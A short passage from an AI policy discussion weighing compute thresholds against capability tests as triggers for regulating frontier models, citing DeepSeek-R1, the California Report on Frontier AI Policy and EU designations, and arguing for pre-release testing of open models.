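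The remaining option is a compute threshold followed by tests, as Heim and Koessler suggest. A model that took a lot of compute but isn't dangerous can then pass the tests and avoid further requirements. But a model like DeepSeek-R1 would never be tested, because it falls below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more such models, and the burden would be manageable if the first requirement were only a notification and a short set of tests.

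A regulator could also add a second trigger, so that either high compute or a high score leads to full testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led at Governor Newsom's request, leaves room for this by recommending that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value. The EU's individual designations are a version of this second trigger. But if the Commission waits for public benchmark scores, it will usually act after release, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. To act in time, it would need test results before release from developers below the compute threshold as well.
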